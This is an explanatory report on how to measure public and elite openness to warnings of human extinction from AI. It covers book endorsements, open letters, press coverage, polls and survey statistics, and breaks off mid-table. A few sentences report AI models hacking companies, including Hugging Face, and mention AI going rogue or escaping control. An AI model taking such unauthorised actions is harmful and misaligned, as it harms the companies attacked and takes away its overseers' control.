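# Measuring how open the public and elites are to warnings of human extinction from AI

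## What openness means and why people disagree about it

An extinction warning is a message that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or nearly all humans. Being open to the warning means being willing to hear it out and treat extinction as a serious possibility. This requires less than believing the warning, and much less than acting on it. People who give these warnings disagree about how open the general public and elites are. Elites are people with unusual influence over policy or opinion, such as legislators, officials, security professionals and AI researchers. Some say the world is ready to hear the warning in its bluntest form. Others say it fails to move most people, and that talking about jobs or children works better. Surveys and experiments can settle part of this disagreement, but only after someone defines "ready".

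Warnings of extinction from AI vary in strength. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a mild one, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, go much further. They say that companies are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that everyone will die if one of them succeeds. A co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, writing in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be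 an overriding priority* (2026), thinks extinction could be more likely than not. He describes a sudden route, in which an AI system goes rogue, and a gradual one. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. He says most 20th-century businesses, including cigarette companies, responded to unwelcome evidence about their products by sowing doubt, whereas AI companies flood the debate with possible future dangers. The researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of the warning as a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concern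 is decades old and predates OpenAI and Anthropic (openparliament.ca). Whoever is right, the charge matters for openness because a listener who thinks the warning is advertising has a reason to dismiss it.

### Seven things "ready" can mean

When a campaigner reports that people are ready for this message, the claim could be any of these:

- They are willing to listen, and will sit through the argument without changing the subject.
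- They take it seriously, as something that could happen and deserves an answer.
- They believe it, meaning they think extinction from AI is likely.
- They worry about it.
- They rank it above other issues.
- They support a policy against it, knowing what the policy would cost them.
- They act: they sign, write, give money, march, or change their vote.

Openness covers listening and taking seriously, and none of the rest.

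Ruth, an invented respondent, runs the office of a secondary school in Ohio. She hears a radio interview with someone who thinks AI will kill us all, and she stays in the car to catch the end. She doesn't find the idea silly, and she thinks someone in government should look into it. But she doesn't believe it, and when pressed for a number, she puts the chance at one in twenty. The subject comes up about twice a year, and she is a bit worried when it does. If a pollster asks her to name the country's biggest problems, she says grocery prices and the cost of her mother's care, not AI. She would back a ban on building superintelligence even if it delayed new medicines by some years, because she thinks a one in twenty chance is too high. She has never signed anything about AI and probably never will.

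A campaigner could call Ruth ready because she supports a ban, and a sceptic could call her unready because she left AI off her list of problems. Both would be reporting her answers accurately. The seven meanings of openness aren't steps that people reach in order, since Ruth supports a costly policy against something she doesn't believe will happen. Someone could also believe the warning without being open to it. A man who expects the worst of everything might tick "very likely" when a survey asks whether AI will destroy humanity, but refuse to spend two minutes on the subject.

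Some real members of the elite think like Ruth. One is Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In a comment on the book, which Soares reproduces in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Shanahan doubts that AI is heading towards human extinction, says this may be a failure of imagination on his part, and wants precautions against the worst case anyway. He would count as a "no" in a survey that measured only belief.

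### The case for saying it bluntly

People who fear superintelligence are often told to talk about something more palatable, such as job losses or chatbots that help bioterrorists. Soares and Yudkowsky give four reasons to refuse.

The first argument for openness about extinction is honesty, and it is partly practical. A speaker who privately thinks job losses are a side issue will sound slightly off when arguing about them, and listeners will conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something. Soares's favourite example, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to mention extinction explicitly and to ask for stronger rules. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and it was still vetoed. Meanwhile, politicians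 such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described AI regulation as a gift to China or to the big incumbents. Soares takes this as a sign that nobody had heard a warning about extinction, since people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. A friend of his who helped to write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both readings.

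The second reason is how listeners receive the warnings. Soares describes a dinner at which the boldest thing his companions dared to say was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he was much more worried about AI systems improving themselves until a superintelligence wiped everyone out, a process that might start within three years. Soares explains this by social cues, arguing that listeners treat extinction as embarrassing if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious, serious threat. He also cites the endorsements the book collected, and the book's website lists politicians' remarks under the title *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*.

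Another reason is that rules against deepfakes, or even against AI-assisted bioterrorism, mostly wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence, and a society won't halt a race it doesn't know is happening. The last reason is that they think there isn't time to lead people gradually from familiar harms to extinction.

Only the reception argument depends on the audience being ready. It requires a willingness to listen and to take the warning seriously, mostly among officials and mostly in private. MIRI's post acknowledges that no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would yet endorse it in public. The arguments about remedies and time are that the warning is necessary, so they would stand even if surveys found every audience indifferent or hostile.

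The dinners are weak evidence, though. Officials who agree to dine with people worried about AI are not typical, and Soares reports a suspicion that they say what they think their supporters want to hear. He also reads ambiguous signs generously. On a podcast, Cruz asked Elon Musk, rather dismissively, how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was. Some of Soares's friends, who seem to have been looking for belief, took the question as a bad sign. Soares seems to have been looking for openness, and he took it as a good sign because the senator was at least thinking about the danger.

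### The case for starting somewhere else

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause extinction but object to leading with that warning. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They argue that when few voters care about an issue, lobbies and officials decide it among themselves, and that the AI industry lobby is strong. Safety rules therefore need public demand, and they see three psychological barriers to building it with warnings of extinction.

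One reason people might reject warnings of extinction is that they avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory in social psychology, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging harder to their existing view of the world and by minimising or rejecting the reminder. If so, a message like "everyone dies" would catch people's attention, but they would dismiss it straight afterwards.

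People also underestimate how fast exponential growth is, even when they are educated and know about the bias. Many extinction scenarios have AI speeding up its own improvement, so people with this bias find the jump from today's chatbots to catastrophe within a few years unrealistic and dismiss the urgency too.

The last is a lack of personal reference. People engage with information they can tie to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films depict one with killer robots and heroes, which makes the subject feel like fiction. A parent, by contrast, can easily imagine a child growing attached to a chatbot and coming to harm.

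Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages, and existential risk came last. Their more ambitious argument is that outrage over teenage suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, which regulators could later use to address catastrophic risks. Separate concerns about clean air, wildlife and energy security merged into "the environment" in much this way. They call this route plausible rather than automatic, and admit that it could stop at parental controls for chatbots.

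Readiness here means ranking the issue highly and acting on it. By this standard, the extinction warning would have failed with Ruth, no matter how long she sat in the car.

Trippenbach and colleagues say that applying the psychology to AI is inferential and that they have no direct experimental evidence for it. They also discuss the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and, by their account, moved the public. They answer that viewers already knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities, so nuclear war had the personal reference that AI lacks. That's reasonable, but it weakens the case for the first barrier, because a film about mass death should have set off the same defences. So should news stories about dead teenagers, which they cite as the AI topic that the public did respond to. Judging by their examples, personal reference explains most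 of the difference in how the public responds.

In mid-2026, a tech founder restated this position in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The founder credits all three barriers to Trippenbach and colleagues, but the third differs from theirs: stories that move people need a victim to rescue, and extinction leaves nobody to rescue and no part to play. The founder also distinguishes between audiences, arguing that extinction is the wrong frame for building public pressure but that the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

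ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap", which the group wants to close through online video makers. If he is right, most people have barely heard the warning, let alone rejected it. Trippenbach and colleagues point to three years of prominent warnings without mass mobilisation, but *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a conversation that had largely died out by March 2026. Protest turnout can't show whether people heard the warnings and were unmoved or never heard them.

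A conversation about AI can cover both extinction and present harms. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises saying "human extinction" plainly and grounding the conversation in incidents that have already happened, such as deepfake fraud.

Both camps could be right about their own kind of readiness, since a senator can take the warning seriously while voters rank it below grocery prices. They disagree about how an ordinary person responds to a blunt warning. Soares expects listeners to take a confident speaker seriously, while terror management theory predicts that they will push the warning away. An experiment can test these predictions. Opinion surveys can't show whether rules for chatbots would ever lead to rules for superintelligence, because that depends on politics.

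### Terms for reading a survey

In a *probability sample*, the researchers know each population member's chance of being selected, for instance because they drew home addresses at random. A *convenience sample* is made up of whoever they could reach. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, and people who choose to attend such a talk can't represent people who don't. Many commercial polls fall between these two types. They use opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, and then select or weight respondents to match the population on traits such as age and education. If panel members are keener on technology than the rest of the population, this matching won't necessarily remove the difference.

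The *margin of error* is how far a survey result may be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 people and about 6 for 250, so halving the margin takes four times the sample. The margin doesn't include errors caused by a badly worded question or a skewed panel.

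A *non-attitude* is an answer that someone makes up on the spot, having had no view before the question came. The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues showed this by asking Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which doesn't exist. Across a series of such surveys, 20 to 40 percent offered opinions on laws they had never heard of. In one experiment, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share giving an opinion on the Act from 24 to 4 percent. When HuffPost and the pollster YouGov asked about the Act online, 15 percent gave a view on repealing it. Among Republicans who were told that President Obama wanted it repealed, 39 percent disagreed. *Fictitious issues revisited* finds that respondents work out what the question probably means and answer that, rather than answering at random. Ruth's one in twenty may well be a non-attitude, since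 nobody had ever asked her for a number before.

*Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that it is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and stronger still when an interviewer is present. Pew recommends asking respondents to choose between two opposed statements instead. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* describes a problem that could also affect the question "AI will wipe out humanity: agree or disagree?"

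*Salience* is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. Poll results on it depend heavily on whether the pollster supplies a list. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58 percent picked it, but only 35 percent named it when they had to answer in their own words. Similarly, Ruth would never volunteer AI as the country's biggest problem, but she might pick it from a list.

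## What endorsements, open letters and press coverage can show

Campaigners who say people are ready for warnings of human extinction from AI rarely have a survey to cite, so they point to who has praised a book, who has signed a letter, and how often the subject is in the news. This evidence costs little to collect, and some of it comes from people who risked their reputations to provide it. Its weakness is that someone chose whom to ask and usually kept no record of who refused.

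Endorsements, open letters and press coverage can all be judged by comparing how likely they would be if the people in question were open to the warning with how likely they would be if those people weren't. If the two likelihoods are about the same, the evidence can't help show whether they are open to it.

### The praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

A couple of months before the book came out, Soares argued in his MIRI essay that the advance praise for it was "pretty solid evidence" that people will listen to blunt warnings about AI danger. To his credit, he also explained how he and Yudkowsky had collected the praise.

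They cold-emailed famous people, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Many media personalities said they generally don't endorse books, though many offered an interview instead. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book in private. They had much more success with people they could reach through a thin personal connection, such as a friend who grew up with the son of a well-connected economist. Almost everyone in that group reacted warmly, and most gave a solid endorsement.

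Soares thinks the team approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and the seventh said they had no time, which Soares admits may have been a polite no. This is the only group for which he gives a total, and he gives it from memory. The team had tried to keep a table of everyone they contacted, but it became chaotic.

MIRI's post *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* names seven endorsers who were already on record as seriously worried about smarter-than-human AI, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. All seven are among the 23 people quoted on the book's main praise page. They were worried before the book, so their blurbs can't show that a blunt message reaches people who weren't already worried.

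### What the blurbs commit their writers to

Someone who praises a book may agree with it or may only think the subject deserves a hearing. A simple test is to add "and I think the authors are wrong" to the blurb. If that contradicts the rest of the blurb, the writer agrees with the book; otherwise, the blurb doesn't show whether they agree.

Soares names only Shanahan among his seven, but the book's website quotes six former officials, advisers and officers from the security world, which would fit five plus Shanahan. Four of the blurbs below are on MIRI's *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares gives the other two, from Fiona Hill and Emma Sky. The praise page also lists Brooke Taylor, who runs a company called Defending Our Country, under national security. The table leaves out Taylor's one-line blurb because it is about AI war rather than extinction, but Taylor's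 listing means the match with Soares's seven isn't certain. Sorting the blurbs is a matter of judgement, and another reader might move one or two.

| Endorser | What the blurb amounts to | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal, former White House official | The authors make a compelling case that artificial general intelligence will almost certainly lead to human annihilation | Agrees |
| R.P. Eddy, former White House official | Calls the book a warning and demands guardrails, while still betting on humanity | Agrees, without mentioning extinction |
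| Fiona Hill, former White House official | A serious book and an urgent plea to step back from self-annihilation | Leans towards agreeing |
| Emma Sky, former adviser to US forces in Iraq | Mostly reports what the authors argue, and praises their credibility | Deserves discussion |
| Suzanne Spaulding, former Homeland Security official | The issue demands attention, but readers needn't agree with the prediction | Deserves discussion |
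| Jack Shanahan, retired general | Sceptical about extinction, but wants prudent steps against the worst case | Doubts it, favours caution |

All six seem open to the warning in the sense used here, since they heard it out and treat it as serious, but only two or three clearly believe it. So if these six are among Soares's seven, the same approach gives six for openness and perhaps two for belief, whereas Soares reports "five".

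The other endorsers' views are just as mixed. The actor Stephen Fry thinks humanity is sleepwalking into disaster. The security expert Bruce Schneier says that sceptics and believers both need to understand the arguments, and the philosopher Huw Price invites readers to say what the authors get wrong. In a blurb on a publisher's page for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yoshua Bengio says only that exploring such scenarios helps to surface critical risks and questions. Yet he signed the 2023 extinction statement, which suggests that a careful blurb can considerably understate how worried its writer is.

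How a blurb is sorted can also depend on which version is used. A shorter list on the book's website includes only the first sentence of Spaulding's blurb, omitting her remark that readers don't have to agree. Anyone sorting from that list would probably count her as agreeing. Shanahan's shorter version keeps his scepticism but omits the words "Regardless of where one stands".

### How far five out of seven can go

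Suppose for a moment that the seven were a random sample of national security professionals. Five of seven is 71 percent. The usual formula for the margin of error breaks down with so few people, and would put the upper limit at 105 percent. Wilson's formula copes better with small samples. For a share p among n people, with z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

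For five of seven, the true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 92 percent, even under the generous assumption of random selection.

That's a wide range, but Soares doesn't need a precise figure. He needs the result to be much likelier in a community that is ready than in one that isn't. Assume that 70 percent of people in a ready community would praise the book, and 20 percent in an unready one. Nobody has measured these rates, and they are only here to show how the argument works. The chance of a particular set of five people praising the book and the other two not doing so is:

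- in a ready community, 0.7⁵ × 0.3² = 0.0151
- in an unready community, 0.2⁵ × 0.8² = 0.000205

The first is about 74 times the second, a strong result from seven people. Someone who had put the chance of readiness at 10 percent would now have to put it at nearly 90 percent.

The seven may not have been typical, because people usually send a manuscript to those they expect to like it, or can reach through a friend. If those approached in the unready community were friendlier than average, and 50 percent of them would praise the book, the chance that all seven would do so becomes 0.5⁷ = 0.0078. The ratio then falls from 74 to about 2, and the person who started at one in ten ends up at 18 percent.

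If the authors picked friendly people in an unready community, they would have done so in a ready one too, so the rate of full praise there should also go up. If it rises to 90 percent, the calculation gives 0.0059, and full praise from five out of seven people becomes slightly more likely in the unready community, because in the ready one we would expect more than five.

The strength of the argument depends almost entirely on how the authors picked the seven blurbs, which Soares doesn't explain. Collecting twenty more in the same way wouldn't fix this problem.

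The blurbs do disprove the stronger claim that no serious security figure would ever put their name to a book with this title. A single counterexample is enough, however hard the authors looked for it. The MIRI colleague reports that people in Washington were surprised Shanahan had supplied a blurb at all.

### Other reasons for the praise

Some of the praise may be courtesy, since it is awkward to refuse a blurb to a friend of a friend. But people can always decline politely by saying they lack time, and this book's title makes endorsing it riskier than usual. A commenter on *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thinks such a title makes readers check whether the book is the work of cranks, so its endorsers are vouching for more than its prose. Endorsers' later actions are a better guide to their views, because politeness no longer requires anything of them. According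 to the colleague's post, Wolfsthal shared the book's announcement on LinkedIn with some enthusiasm.

The endorsements depend on who is willing to speak publicly as well as on whom the authors approached. All six people in the table are *former* officials, advisers or officers. The MIRI colleague had recently spoken to serving members of the legislative and executive branches and their staff, and many of them declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Retired people can speak freely, and they may be saying what their successors think, but the blurbs can't show whether they are. Measuring the gap between private and public views requires other methods.

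The last rival explanation for the warm reception, which Soares credits to blunt speech, is that AI systems had improved a great deal by 2025. That alone could have made people more willing to listen to anyone on the subject, even someone who spoke timidly. The friend who helped to draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people in Washington would accept, but pointed out that success in 2025 doesn't show the same approach would have worked in 2023.

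By 2026 this explanation had become harder to dismiss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the new momentum for slowing AI to a summer of unsettling leaps in capabilities. State legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws cited AI agents hacking companies as a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But politicians and journalists may be wrong about the cause, and years of blunt warnings could have taught them how to interpret the hacks when they came. Timing alone can't separate the effects of the warnings from those of better AI, since the two arrived together. Separating them would require comparing people who hear different messages in the same week.

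### A bill that proved both sides right

The veto of California's SB 1047 does little to show whether the bill was too timid, as Soares thinks, or slightly too controversial, as his friend thinks. A veto was fairly likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is near one.

The remarks by Cruz and Vance about China and the big technology companies can't show how either man understood SB 1047. In the words Soares quotes, both were talking about AI regulation in general, and neither mentions the bill. Besides, opponents of a bolder bill would probably have made the same points more forcefully.

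After Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was set on a suicidal race, while Soares was pleased that he was engaging with the real problem. These reactions may be compatible. Vance showed openness by treating loss of control as a real possibility that needs an answer, but he declined to back a policy against it.

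Scott Alexander, who endorsed the book, noticed something similar in his *Book Review*. The incrementalists and MIRI each hold their position sincerely, and each "coincidentally" finds that their own message also makes better publicity. That is a reason to write predictions down first. Before the vote on a bill, Soares could have said what would count against his view, perhaps that its sponsors call it a defence against extinction while its opponents still talk only about China and big companies. His friend could have named a milder bill whose failure would count against the case for watering down. Neither prediction would settle the matter, but at least one of the two might have had to change their mind.

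### Three open letters

Readers of an open letter can ask what the text commits a signer to, who signed, and out of how many.

The wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement comes close to openness as defined here, because it names extinction and calls reducing the risk a global priority. It doesn't specify how large the risk is, so a signer might think extinction very unlikely but still worth preventing. Later retellings tend to characterize the size of the risk. On Apple Books, the publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that hundreds of AI luminaries warned of a "serious risk" of extinction, but the sentence they signed doesn't call the risk serious. The list of names shows that many prominent people in the field were willing to use the word "extinction" in public. It doesn't show what share of the field they were, since it leaves out everyone who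 saw the statement and didn't sign. It also doesn't show what the public thinks of the statement, which has to be measured with polls, whose results depend on their wording.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is more demanding and harder to interpret. Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The preamble lists extinction among several concerns, including the loss of jobs and freedom, and someone could sign because of any of them. Signers ranged from Bengio and Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, so support for the ban crosses political lines. Because anyone could sign online, the number of signatures mostly reflects how widely the link was shared.

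*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of leading AI companies, has the best data on who signed. Its signers see "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human ability to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support international work on tools that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. The letter doesn't mention extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz counts this omission among the key reasons the letter succeeded, because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Soares, whom he quotes, calls it "softpedaling".

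The letter alone is poor evidence of openness to the extinction warning. Some signers went further in their own comments, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race to survive. Others could have signed because they worry about hacking. When Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026), he cited the recent hacking incidents and asked for rules on national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity.

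Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures at each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These are shares of everyone who works at each company, including people who may never have seen the letter, so they don't show that the other 90 percent or more disagreed with it. Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting before the launch, says that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were circulating the petition and that it had reached staff at DeepMind. It doesn't say how many people received it. If only 1,000 people at Anthropic had seen the letter when Trask counted, 55 percent of them would have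 signed. The 1,000 is made up, but 9.8 percent is no better as a measure of opinion. The Google row may also count signers who aren't in its staff total. Google has far more than 10,219 employees, so that figure looks like a count for DeepMind, but the signers include a security officer from Google Cloud.

People who don't sign a letter may still agree with it. Sam Altman didn't sign, but in an interview published the same day he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). Signing was also easier for some people than for others. Anthropic publicly supported the letter and its chief executive signed it, which may partly explain why its share is the highest. In akrolsmir's launch-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of 1,134 signers, or 24 percent, are anonymous. About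 half the signers were anonymous in another staff letter, which backed Anthropic in a dispute with the US defence secretary, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. If people hide their names because signing feels risky, the anonymous share is a rough measure of that risk and is worth reporting alongside the total.

Timing also matters. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (2026), note that the letter appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face. A well-organised group can also usually find people to sign a letter for its side. Shortly before this letter, another had collected signatures in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Willison, 2026).

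### Press coverage, sales and searches

The home page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists places that have mentioned it, from *The Atlantic* and CNN to the magazine of the retirement lobby AARP and Bannon's show *War Room*. This shows that editors with very different audiences thought the book worth mentioning, but not that they or their audiences agreed with it. A mocking review counts as a mention, and Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* includes reactions from several readers who disliked the book.

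A single piece of coverage can also be evidence both for and against openness. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced an interview with Soares by reporting that the conversation about extinction had died out, but added that if there is even a chance he is right, "I think we need to hear him out". Here one broadcaster was open to the warning while reporting that the public had lost interest. Counting articles would show only that Soares had been interviewed again.

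Someone who wanted to use coverage properly would start from a fixed set of outlets and take a random sample of their articles about AI, rather than searching for "extinction" and counting the hits. The first number to report is the share of those articles that mention extinction at all. Two people would then code each mention, without seeing each other's answers, as endorsing the warning, reporting it neutrally, rejecting it or joking about it. Their agreement needs correcting for luck, usually with Cohen's kappa:

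κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the coders agree on 85 percent of articles and chance would produce 60 percent agreement, kappa is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. That's passable, but a small change from one year to the next could still come from inconsistent coding. Even with perfect coding, the result describes what editors publish, and learning what readers think of it requires asking them.

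Sales seem closer to a measure of public interest, because people have to pay, but a bestseller rank only compares a book with the others selling that week. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post, reports that the book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction, and number 8 for hardcovers. A rank also depends on how concentrated sales are, so a few thousand committed people buying early can raise it more than the same number of curious strangers buying over a year. The authors had asked their supporters to pre-order, and in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares explained that pre-orders count towards the first week's sales, which decide the ranking.

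Even if the book sold very well, its buyers would be a small share of the public. If 100,000 Americans had bought it (an invented figure), that would be fewer than one adult in 2,500. Star ratings are even weaker evidence of public opinion. The Apple Books page shows an average of 4.7 out of 5, but from only 78 ratings, all by people willing to pick up a book with that title.

Search data at least covers people who never buy books. The usual source, Google Trends, reports how popular a search term is relative to its own peak, on a scale from 0 to 100. A jump from 20 to 100 means five times the share of searches, but the share could be tiny at both points. People may type "will AI kill us all" because they are frightened, because they heard a comedian mention it, or because they are writing an essay, so the data shows when interest rose more reliably than why. A researcher could check whether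 searches rose after the book came out in September 2025 or only after the hacking reports of July 2026, and compare them with searches for "AI jobs" over the same weeks to rule out a general rise in interest in AI. A rise after the book would support Soares, but only as evidence that people were curious.

### Scoring what politicians say

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a collection of politicians' remarks. In a good example of openness, one politician says that thoughtful people worry about the end of humanity and "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". Another mentions Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, while objecting to a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That remark could express a sincere fear of extinction, or it could be a colourful way to defend states' rights. The book's authors chose the remarks, so readers can't tell how many politicians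 have said nothing of the kind.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on LessWrong, starts from the full list of members of Congress instead. It used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. It then used GPT-4o to score the members on how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), how concerned they are about existential risk, and how much they focus on competition with China. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

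The post lists 21 of the 535 members of Congress as taking AGI seriously. According to its notes on each member, ten are also concerned about safety, four more are partly or possibly concerned, and seven aren't, mostly because they worry about losing a race to China. The seven include Senator Elissa Slotkin and Representative Nancy Mace, who are from opposite parties. So taking AGI seriously doesn't make a politician receptive to the extinction warning.

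The search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members. The author was right to leave them off the charts, because a lack of quotes isn't evidence of a low score. These members might be hostile, uninterested, or among those who praise the book in private. One commenter who works in policy warned that even the members who do speak may not believe what they say, and that their votes may match neither their statements nor their beliefs.

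The scoring is also noisy, as the author acknowledges. The second model spreads its probability over several scores, and the author takes the average. If it gives 90 and 30 equal probability, the member gets 60, which fits neither interpretation. The author spot-checked some scores and checked many of the quotes, finding at least one minor mistake. A more reliable version would have two people score a random sample of members by hand and use kappa to measure their agreement with the model. Repeating the exercise every few months with the same models and instructions would then show whether Congress is talking differently, even if the scores are too crude to rank individual members.

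Starting from a full list is the method's main advantage over blurbs and letters, because the people who said nothing stay in view.

### Keeping a record of who refuses

Readers need to know how many people refused or never replied to work out how much support a list of endorsements could represent. Suppose a campaigner asks 100 officials to endorse a warning, and 20 agree, ten refuse and 70 never reply. The campaigner is likely to report that 67 percent of those who answered said yes. But the true share of the 100 officials who would endorse the warning could be anywhere from 20 percent, if all the silent officials would have refused, to 90 percent, if all of them would have agreed.

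So anyone collecting endorsements or signatures should keep a log. It takes an extra minute per person and should contain:

- the list of people to approach, written before the first email goes out, with the rule for choosing them;
- each person's connection to the asker, and whether they had already spoken publicly about the danger;
- whether they hold office or have retired, and whether their employer has taken a side;
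- the date, the exact request, what the asker showed them, and any big AI news that week;
- the outcome: public agreement, qualified agreement, private praise only, refusal with the reason given, or no reply;
- the full text of what they wrote, before anyone shortens it for a cover;
- for a letter, how many people received it, and how many signed anonymously;
- the number of yeses the asker expected beforehand.

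The private praise is the hardest to report, because officials spoke on the understanding that nobody would name them. But MIRI could publish counts without identifying anyone. It could report, for example, that it approached 60 serving officials, and that 25 praised the book privately but none would do so publicly.

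## Wording a question about belief in extinction from AI

Two polls from September 2026, after a summer of AI hacking incidents, seem to give very different pictures of public opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that a Politico poll, run by the London firm Public First, found 17 percent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and a sceptic the second.

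Unlike someone collecting endorsements, a pollster chooses whom to ask and can count the people who don't care. But the results still depend on the wording of the question, which matters a great deal when most respondents have rarely thought about the subject.

### What pollsters have asked

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best sample but no question about extinction. It reports two waves of a probability-based panel, the first in February and March 2026 and the second in June and July. The closest question is about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, which 42 percent expected to be negative in the first wave and 39 percent in the second.

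Weighting makes even a sample this good less precise than its size suggests. Annenberg reports a *design effect* of 1.67, so its 1,320 respondents provide about as much information as 790 people from a simple random sample. The margin of error is therefore 3.5 percentage points rather than the 2.7 that the usual formula gives.

Quinnipiac may come closest to having both a good sample and a question about survival. Live interviewers called random phone numbers for its July survey of registered voters (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and probably did the same for the September poll. The other polls on extinction recruited people online. YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, began asking Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. Its latest results are in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, and MarketingProfs reports results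 from late 2024. For Yahoo, YouGov (2025) instead asked how likely the destruction of humanity was. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans in June 2023 about the Center for AI Safety's statement. Politico's poll covered the US, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, and the Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives results for all six countries.

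| Poll | Key wording | Answer options | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
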